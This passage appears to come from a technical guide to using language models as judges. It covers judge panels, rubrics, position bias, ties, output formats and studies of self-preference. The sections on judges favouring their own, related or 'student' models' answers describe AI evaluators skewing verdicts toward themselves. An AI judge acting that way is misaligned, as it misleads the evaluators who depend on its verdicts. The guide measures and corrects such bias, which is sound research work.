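| Verdict only | 66.2 | 84.8 |
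| Explanation, then verdict | 65.6 | 85.2 |
| Majority of nine explained verdicts | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Judge first writes its own reference answer | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o supplies the reference answer | 67.7 | 86.4 |
| PREPAIR | 67.9 | 85.8 |
| Two rounds of debate between roles | 62.3 | 84.1 |
| Several aspects compared in one pass | 60.8 | 78.0 |

Reference answers helped modestly, asking for an explanation had almost no effect, and debate made verdicts worse. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier that had not been trained to reason at length, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models, which have a clear advantage on code and other checkable tasks. Asking an ordinary model to explain itself does not replace that training. In Kohli's tests, asking for explanations lowered the accuracy of a nine-judge panel from 72.0% to 69.2%.

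Adding a short, specific criterion to the judge's prompt can improve its accuracy. Lail and Markham, who work for an evaluation company, added one sentence for each type of task. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3 points overall and by 12 in mathematics. They wrote the criteria before collecting any results, so they didn't tune them to the test. Accuracy didn't improve on precise instructions, which already state what a good answer must do.

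Longer rubrics leave the judge to decide how much each criterion counts, and Cao and colleagues found that judges differ mainly in these weights. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2%.

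The team then used logistic regression to learn how much to weight each quality to match the reference labels. Learned weights for the same six qualities raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.8 points across four judges, compared with 1.2 to 3.0 points for listing the qualities in a rubric. Using the full set of 87 qualities needed a few hundred labels to help reliably. Two of the four judges got worse with 32 labels per dataset, but all four improved with 256. The method takes many calls, with 12 per pair to judge six qualities in both orders.

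### Panels of judges

The case for panels is that different models should make different mistakes, so a majority vote should cancel some of them. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues, in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. The argument depends on how independent the errors are. Kohli measures this with a formula from survey sampling:

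n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, and n_eff is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information. Nine judges from seven families classified 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so n_eff was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three judges with the same average correlation would give about 1.7.

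The panel was right on 72.0% of these items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of this kind, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and on 1,000 preference pairs from the original RewardBench it was right on 95.5% and the panel on 92.7%. Using judges from different developers hardly helped, because in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different families. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

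Kohli used the reference labels to identify the best judge, which an evaluator without labels can't do. In that case, a small panel offers some protection against picking a poor judge. Its split votes also show which pairs to send to people, because accuracy fell from 90.9% on unanimous items to 63.1% on the rest.

Judges may also agree with one another because they share preferences that people don't have. The table gives the average correlations between individual raters' scores in Mukherjee and colleagues' study.

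| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. Even averaging an unlimited number of judges was projected to give scores further from the human scores than another person's would be. On task quality, which had verifiable requirements, averaging two judges was enough to match a person. In a separate set of 2,430 pairwise comparisons of health advice, kappa was 0.45 between judges and 0.13 between judges and people. Human disagreement could explain part of that gap, but the data don't show how often people agreed with one another.

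Agreement among judges is weak evidence that their rankings are valid. The four judges on *Magis-Bench* ranked 23 models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The ranking therefore barely depends on which of the four does the grading, but human examiners might still rank the models differently.

### When the models overtake the judge

A judge can sometimes assess answers it could not have produced, because finding a flaw in a proof can be easier than writing the proof. To test whether a judge can do this, the evaluator can have it answer the labelled prompts itself, then compare the accuracy of its verdicts on the prompts it solved with their accuracy on those it failed. If its verdicts on the failed prompts are close to guesswork, the judge needs a reliable reference answer or a tool such as a code runner, or an expert should replace it.

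Giving the judge a reference answer from a stronger source can help when a question has a correct answer. With GPT-4o's reference answers, Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 83.1% to 87.8%. References help less with open-ended requests, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. When the judges in Liu and colleagues' study wrote their own references, their average accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 70.7% to 69.4%.

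Human labels are still necessary. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The validation result holds only for the exact setup tested. Jha changed one judge's output from a structured JSON object to a single constrained token and kept the prompt, temperature and random seed the same. The judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the reversals, 146 went from A to B and 3 from B to A. After any change to the judge's version, prompt or output format, the evaluator should rerun the judge on the saved pairs. When a stronger model joins the comparison, the evaluator also needs new human verdicts on pairs that include it, because the saved pairs contain none of its answers.

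## Judges that favour their own or related models

A language model that judges its own answers often prefers them, and it may be right to. Suppose model A compares its answers with model B's and picks its own 70% of the time. The judge has added only 2 percentage points if A's answers deserve to win 68% of those comparisons, but 20 if they deserve to win half. Self-preference is this excess over the deserved win rate, and family preference is the same excess for other models in the judge's family. Measuring either requires an estimate of how often the answers deserve to win, and researchers who estimate this differently have reached very different conclusions.

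### When the judge's own answer is better

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and others. When any two of these models judged the same summaries, the support each gave its own added up to more than 100%. Without self-preference the total should be about 100%, but the excess doesn't show which model was biased. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own work, their self-preference changed roughly in proportion to how well they recognised it. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

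It is easier to tell which answer deserves to win when the answers can be checked. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at problems that exactly one of the two models had solved. On mathematics, when the judge Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still preferred that solution 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model is rarely the one that got the problem wrong.

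A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, whichever model wrote the wrong one, so the 86% is not necessarily due to favouritism.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another bad one

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML:

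1. Find prompts on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, according to the reference labels.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with one from a third model that also lost to the same rival, and ask the judge again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

Rerunning four earlier sets of experiments with this control showed that uncertainty about difficult prompts explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'.

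Judges differed widely around the average. A judge that supported the substitute more than its own answer counted as a reduction of over 100%, which offset judges with a clear bias. Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong answers 20 points more support than the substitutes on mathematics, though on only 20 problems, and Llama 3.3 70B gave its own 23 points more on a test of knowledge. The two bad answers are also only roughly matched, since one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. On open-ended tasks, other models supplied the reference labels.

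### Comparing different judges on the same candidate

The other main approach needs no reference labels. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used one judge from each of four open-weight families to compare answers from all four. The 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two answer orders and four judges gave 9,312 judgments. No judge saw an answer it had written, so the experiment measures only family preference.

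The table shows each family's share of the available support, in percent. The second column of figures can be calculated from the first, because a judge's support for the four families must average 50%.

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the other three | Gap within the judge | Other judges' support for it | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | +16.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 |
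| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | +5.7 | 45.9 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | +5.6 | 50.9 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | +7.6 |

Comparing different judges on the same family controls for the strength of that family's answers, and it shows that Yi's judge favours Yi as much as Qwen's judge favours Qwen. Comparing one judge's preferences across families instead makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's. The gaps within judges have a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry scores, so they mostly reflect which family wrote the stronger answers.

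The gaps between judges, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, slightly overstate how much a related judge adds to a family's score compared with a neutral one. The other three judges also favour their own families, which lowers the scores they give to other families. If every judge adds δ points to its own family's score in each comparison, every other family loses δ in one of its three comparisons under that judge, or δ/3 on average. The measured gap is therefore δ + δ/3, and the average gap of 6.7 points implies a δ of about 5 points.

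Differences in quality that people can see don't seem to explain why judges favour answers from their own model family. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdicts to the analysis left this family effect almost unchanged. Each judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, that it gave tokens in other families' answers. Allowing for this difference in predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. A judge may favour text because it is predictable, or the same training may shape both the probabilities it assigns and the verdicts it gives.

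When one judge in a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Favouritism explains at most part of this difference, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts. A panel of Gemma alone differed on 58.3% of outcomes, mainly because Gemma often chose answers by their position.

### Newer judges and conflicting results

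The same comparison between judges suggests a much larger effect in some current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Each answer has seven rivals, so moving up one place raises its win rate by 14.3 percentage points, and moving up 1.22 places raises it by about 17.

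GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing answers, while the other judges ranked them above about 48%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate by its own verdicts, 99.4%, but most of that was not self-preference, since the other judges gave it about 86%. Qwen3.8 27B won only 18.8% of comparisons by its own verdicts, but the other judges gave it even less, about 14%. These gaps show that each of the three judges rated its own answers more favourably than the other judges did. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known which judges are right.

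Other studies have found smaller or opposite effects:

- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to allow for quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both themselves and their families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
- Using the gap between judges, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
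- *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares ordinary judges, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps. Five of the six judges favoured themselves, but two of the six were harsher on answers from models of their own type.
- In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the researchers subtracted both the human scores and the outside judges' average, and found no family preference in the three families they tested. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) made a similar double correction and found a positive effect for most related pairs.

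Some of this conflict comes from the methods. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders only 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42% for answers from other models. But that baseline comes from Sonnet's own verdicts on different candidates. If most judges would also have marked down Sonnet's style, the gap is weak evidence of how Sonnet treats its own answers. The within-judge gaps in the table above have the same problem, although matching the scores makes it less severe here.

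The bias towards a judge's own or related models varies too much between judges and tasks for a published figure to correct it. Evaluators have to measure it on the candidates and prompts they are using.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

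The researchers then told each judge either that a set was its own or that it was another language model's. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of the set's true source. Six of the ten judges raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. The judges gave all these ratings separately. In a pairwise prompt, one answer would be labelled as the judge's own and the other as another model's, so the increase and the decrease might add up.

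Naming the models seems to matter less. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A judge may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the labels on two summaries could reverse the preferences of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but on only one of their two sets of articles.

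An evaluator can accidentally reveal authorship by asking a model to compare two answers in the same conversation where it wrote one of them. This probably works like labelling that answer as the model's own, so the comparison should start in a fresh conversation.

### Candidates trained on the judge's answers

A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers, even if another company built it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Mistral-7B on answers to 30,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the answers for one copy, Gemini 1.5 Flash for another and Llama 3.3 70B for the third. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against one another.

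The bias was measured as how far a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the win rates the two teachers gave that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 23.6% of that average. If the students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the effect was close to zero. All the large effects involved Gemini, so they may partly reflect a difference between Gemini's preferences and those of the other two models.

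The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. It was 8.9% when the judge was another model in the teacher's series and 2.8% when it came from an older series in the same family. The effect also fell, to 5.2%, when the teacher only chose between the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy.

Hiding model names can't remove this bias, because the judges performed close to chance when asked to recognise their students' answers. They seem to respond to the writing itself. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the effect for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, but paraphrasing didn't reduce the bias in a separate test against human verdicts.

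Shared training data may also explain why some judges favour models with different names. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied 12 judges of image captions and found that models in some families favoured one another. They suggest that reused components and overlapping training data caused this.

### Safeguards and their costs

To exclude related judges, the evaluator lists each candidate's developer, base model and any known teacher, then removes any judge on the list. This may rule out the most accurate judges, especially when the candidates come from several leading developers. Using a weaker, unrelated judge is usually worth it if that judge passes validation, because random errors only shrink the winner's lead, while favouritism can reverse the result. The rule can't catch undisclosed teachers, and many developers don't say which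 models' answers they trained on.

If related judges are unavoidable, the panel should include the same number for each candidate, plus some unrelated judges. A panel of four costs about four times as much as a single judge. Balancing the panel cancels the bias only if the related judges favour their own sides equally. If one adds 8 points for its side and the other adds 3, the average of a four-judge panel still shifts by (8 − 3) / 4 = 1.25 points towards the first judge's side. Recalculating the result with each judge left out in turn requires no new judgements and shows whether the winner depends on any one judge.

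Hiding authorship from the judge with neutral labels and a fresh conversation takes almost no effort. Rewriting every answer in a common style adds a model call per answer and can change what users would see, so it works better as a check than as the main evaluation.

To check for this bias when comparing two models, A and B, an evaluator can give the same pairs of responses to a judge from each model's family and to one unrelated judge. Suppose A's judge gives A a 62% win rate and B's judge gives B 49%. These add up to 111% instead of 100%, so there are 11 points of favour to explain. If the unrelated judge gives A 53% and B 47%, A's judge has added 9 points and B's judge 2.

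Using three judges triples the number of calls, and the control needs many pairs. If two judges name different winners on a quarter of the pairs, the difference between the win rates from their verdicts has a margin of error of about 7 points with 200 pairs and 3 points with 1,000. A gap as large as the one Awuni and colleagues found would be hard to detect with only 200 pairs.

Roytburg and colleagues' control also needs reference labels and equally bad answers. Both are easy to get for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For open-ended prompts, Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human labels would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The cheaper labels are only useful if the two scoring models have no ties to the candidates.

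## Order, ties, wording and repetition when collecting verdicts

How the evaluator shows each pair to the judge, and which of the judge's replies the evaluator accepts, can change the winner even when the answers stay the same. An early paper, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024), showed that changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions with ChatGPT as the judge.

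### The steps for one pair

1. Remove model names and other clues to authorship, and start a fresh conversation for each comparison.
2. Write down the question for the judge and the criteria, for example "Which reply would solve this customer's problem?"
3. Choose the response options: a forced choice, a choice with "equal" added, or a scale of preference strength.
4. Ask for a verdict with A first, then for another in a separate call with B first.
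5. Combine the two verdicts by a rule chosen in advance.
6. If the judge gives different verdicts on identical prompts, repeat both orders the same number of times.

The fourth step needs to change for human judges, because someone who sees the same pair twice may remember their first verdict. The evaluator can instead show each order to half of the judges. For side-by-side conversations like HUMAINE's, "order" means which side of the screen each conversation appears on.

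### Combining the two verdicts

An order swap has seven possible outcomes if the judge may answer "equal". The table shows B's score under three common rules.

| A shown first | B shown first | Meaning | Average | Win only if both agree | Keep stable pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B wins in both orders | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | A | A wins in both orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | Reversal towards the first position | ½ | ½ | dropped |
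| B | A | Reversal towards the second position | ½ | ½ | dropped |
| Equal | Equal | Stable tie | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| B once, equal once | (either order) | Partial preference for B | ¾ | ½ | dropped |
| A once, equal once | (either order) | Partial preference for A | ¼ | ½ | dropped |

Suppose a judge compares answers from models A and B on 100 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. B wins both times on 40 pairs and A on 20, the winner changes with the order on 30, and B gets one win and one tie on the other 10. B's win rate is 62.5% if the two verdicts are averaged, 60% if pairs without matching verdicts count as ties, and 66.7% if those pairs are dropped. Averaging is the best default because each answer appears first once, so a judge that always follows position helps neither model, and partial preferences still count. Dropping the unstable pairs exaggerates the lead if those are the pairs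 where the answers are closest in quality.

When position causes a reversal, a different judge or a person can settle it, but a third call to the same judge can't, because the favoured position would win again. Another option is to ask the judge how strong each preference is. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had judges rate strength from 1 to 3 and added the signed ratings from both orders, so a decisive win for A outweighed a slight win for B. This recovers some information from reversals if the ratings are meaningful, but the team had no human labels to check that.

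The evaluator can also leave the verdicts separate and estimate the effect of order. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model can include such a term:

log-odds that the first answer wins = s_first − s_second + β

If β is 0.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. Estimating β still requires varying the order of the answers, and using a single β means assuming that position has the same effect on every pair.

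### Random order or both orders

Showing each pair once, in random order, takes half as many calls as showing it in both orders. Suppose a judge comparing models A and B picks the first answer on 40% of pairs regardless of content, prefers B's answer on another 40%, and prefers A's on the remaining 20%. B would win 80% of comparisons if its answer always came first and 40% if it always came second. Random order gives B 60% on average, the same as judging every pair in both orders.

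For a fixed number of calls, random order and both orders also give similar precision. With 1,000 calls, the standard error is about 1.5 points for 1,000 prompts in random order and 1.7 points for 500 prompts in both orders. Using both orders needs half as many prompts and answers, which matters when experts write the prompts.

However, random order hides position bias in individual verdicts. In this example, the shuffle decides the recorded winner on 40% of pairs, and the data don't show which ones. Anyone who reads the losing answers to learn why they lost will study many that lost only because of the order. The evaluator can still detect the bias because the first answer won 70% of the time, but that sign also disappears if the judge favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

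A reasonable compromise for a large evaluation is to randomize the order and judge a random sample of about 200 pairs in both orders to estimate the reversal rate. If the verdicts will serve as labels for individual pairs, every pair needs to be judged in both orders.

### Position bias changes with the task and the layout

Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and adjusted the summaries to similar lengths to limit length bias. Four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. When the judges had to choose a winner, they changed their verdict between orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. The table splits these reversals by the position the judge favoured, as a percentage of all pairs.

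| Judge | Article before: first summary | Article before: second summary | Article after: first summary | Article after: second summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary placed next to the article. A team that tested DeepSeek with only one layout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Neither layout was better for every judge, so the evaluator should test the layout that the main run will use.

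It was hard to predict from the texts which pairs would reverse. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't easily tell which summary is better. *Judging the Judges* (2024) likewise found that the effect of position depends on the difference in quality between the answers.

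Reversal rates vary greatly between tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges at temperature 0 with built-in reasoning turned off. Among the 16 judges in its consistency test, the median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 12.7% on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

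A single test of position bias can be misleading, as results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show. In Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench audit, its choices were only 4.1 points away from an even split between positions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the model on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and found 908 cases where its verdict depended on order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases and whichever came first in only one.

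### Why noise alone can't reverse more than half the verdicts

Some reversals happen because the judge is random, and a simple calculation limits how many. Suppose a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p in each call, independently of order. The winner changes if it picks that answer in one call and the other answer in the second, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

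The chance of a reversal is 18% when p is 0.9 and 42% when p is 0.7. It peaks at 50% when p is 0.5 and the judge is guessing. Even if p differs from pair to pair, the average chance can't exceed 50%. So if the reversal rate is above 50% by more than sampling error, order affects the verdict.

In the four-family panel that Awuni and colleagues used to study family preference, swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs. The rates by judge were 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q will reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88, and Yi's to about 0.63. Without Gemma, the panel would have stayed within the limit, since the other three judges average 47.6%.

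A reversal rate below 50% doesn't rule out an effect of answer order. Repeating some prompts without changing the order gives a stricter limit. If noise alone caused reversals, swapping the answers would change the winner no more often than repeating the identical prompt does. Zarei and colleagues repeated the comparisons for 50 articles three times, with the article placed after the summaries. The table compares the share of verdicts that changed between identical calls with the reversal rate in the main run.

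| Judge | Changed on an identical repeat | Reversed after an order swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% |

All four reversal rates are below 50%, yet noise explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's and more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's at most.

Another check is the direction of the reversals, since noise should produce about as many towards the first position as towards the second. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a software guide, compares the two counts with an exact test. In *BayesJudge*'s data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 68 reversals towards the second position and 38 towards the first. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 200 tries.

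### A consistent judge can still be wrong

If one answer is better and the judge reverses its verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, because a judge that always chose the answer with more exclamation marks would never reverse, whichever answer was better.

Stability across repeats is even weaker evidence. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again, but it favored one position in about 69% of its verdicts, and its kappa with JudgeBench's labels was only 0.29. A judge can also favor neither position and still judge poorly. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench were within 1.3 points of an even split between positions, yet its kappa with the human labels was the lowest of all 21 judges.

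Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts, so they could measure how consistent each protocol made the judges but not how accurate. Reversal rates can rule out a judge or a prompt, but choosing among the rest requires reference labels.

### Forced choices and the "equal" option

A forced choice captures a judge's slight preferences. But a judge with no preference must also pick a winner, and the order of the responses can then determine the choice. An "equal" option avoids this but adds a source of disagreement, because judges differ in how large a difference must be before they consider one response better.

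People disagree more often about whether two answers are tied than about which is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. When two of them gave different verdicts, 63% of the time one had chosen a tie and the other a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Giving judges a practical definition of a tie should reduce this disagreement, for example "Choose equal if you would be content for the user to receive either answer."

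The treatment of ties also affects how accurate a judge appears. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of MT-Bench's human labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. Ties probably explain much of this gap, because the match rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but that much chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.77 at this match rate.

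Adding an "equal" option to a prompt doesn't reliably make a model judge more consistent. Zarei and colleagues counted a pair as an order disagreement if the winner reversed or if the judge said "equal" in only one order. They then tested a longer procedure, in which the judge first analyzed each summary separately in writing, much as in PREPAIR, and then compared the summaries on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The table's last column gives the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders under the longer procedure. All figures are percentages.

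| Judge and article position | Overall choice, forced | Overall choice, "equal" allowed | By criterion, forced, no analysis | By criterion, "equal" and analysis | Stable winner with "equal" and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28.0 | 37.7 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 45.9 | 42.8 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27.1 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
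| GPT-5-mini, after | 48.6 | 57.2 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25.2 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 23.7 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53.2 | 69.8 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 32.7 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

For overall choices, offering an "equal" option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings. It usually reduced full reversals, but judges often chose "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek almost never chose "equal", but including the option made it choose the first summary more often when the article came before the summaries.

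Combining the option with written analysis reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to forced judging by criterion without analysis, but that baseline was often worse than a forced overall choice. Compared with the overall choice, disagreement fell in seven settings and rose in one, GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This second comparison is rough because the longer procedure gives four verdicts per pair.

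Much of the improvement came from judges declaring ties. With both additions, judges said "equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and found a stable winner in only 9% to 29%. The median disagreement was 4.0% on fluency but 42.7% on informativeness, where choosing between summaries is harder and probably matters more. Because ties can lower a protocol's disagreement rate, that rate is meaningful only alongside the share of stable winners. A thread by LechMazur (2026) on models judging stories in both orders shows the same trade-off. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest reversal rate, 20%, but left many cases unresolved, with only 55% coverage.

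### The signal lost when reversals become ties

Scoring a reversal as half a win for each side removes position bias from the average, but it also removes any real preference on that pair. If a share r of pairs reverse and B wins a share W_stable of the rest, B's overall win rate is

W = 50% + (1 − r) × (W_stable − 50%)

At the four-family panel's reversal rate of 55.4%, a 65% win rate for B on stable pairs becomes 56.7% overall if reversed pairs count as ties, so B's lead over an even split shrinks from 15 points to 6.7. The 56.7% figure is right if the two answers in each reversed pair are equally good, but too low if the judge would have preferred B in most of those pairs had position not affected its verdicts.

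Awuni and colleagues found an average family preference of 6.7 points on all pairs and 21.1 points on stable pairs alone. The larger figure should not be read as a corrected version of the smaller one, because the stable pairs came disproportionately from some judges, such as Qwen, and may also differ in content. When the two calculations give such different results, the evaluator should report both or find a judge that reverses its verdicts less often.

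### Changes of wording and output format

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from ordinary noise. They gave 25 judges 880 items with two equivalent instructions, and repeated an instruction unchanged to measure how often each judge agreed with itself. Compared with that baseline, changing the wording lowered agreement by 4.5 points when judges chose the better of two responses, 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 points when they rated summaries from 1 to 5. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the drop for summaries to 7.4 points, so most of it came from the finer scale.

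Choosing between two answers is less sensitive to wording than rating on a scale, but rewording the prompt can still change individual verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two equivalent prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, even with 20 repeats per prompt. Zarei and colleagues compared prompts with and without the "equal" option. When a judge named a winner under both prompts, the winner differed 10% to 24% of the time. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, repeating an identical prompt changed nearly as many verdicts, so randomness explains most of their changes.

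Telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers is a poor substitute for swapping them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a fairly balanced setup in which adding an instruction meant to remove bias reduced the share of choices for option A to 26.6%. The effect also depended on how the options were labeled.

Output format can matter more than wording. When one judge answered with a single token instead of JSON, it agreed with its original verdicts on only 47.2% of pairs. Jha then supplied the JSON text that surrounds the verdict and took the judge's most likely next token. These verdicts matched the originals 94.6% of the time, so the surrounding text had shifted the judgment.

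Some format changes are less disruptive. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge classified 275 of 299 conversations the same way after its output switched from tags to JSON with the reasoning first. The task, judge and formats all differed from Jha's, so the contrast doesn't show which format is safer. An evaluator can test two formats on the labelled pairs, then choose one and keep it fixed.

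Sending many pairs in one call also needs testing. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared direct calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 with batches of 50 sent through an agent's software. When choosing between responses, Haiku agreed with itself on identical prompts 96.5% of the time with direct calls and 88.1% with batches. The software also did not expose the temperature setting, so batching may not have caused the drop.

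### How often to repeat a comparison

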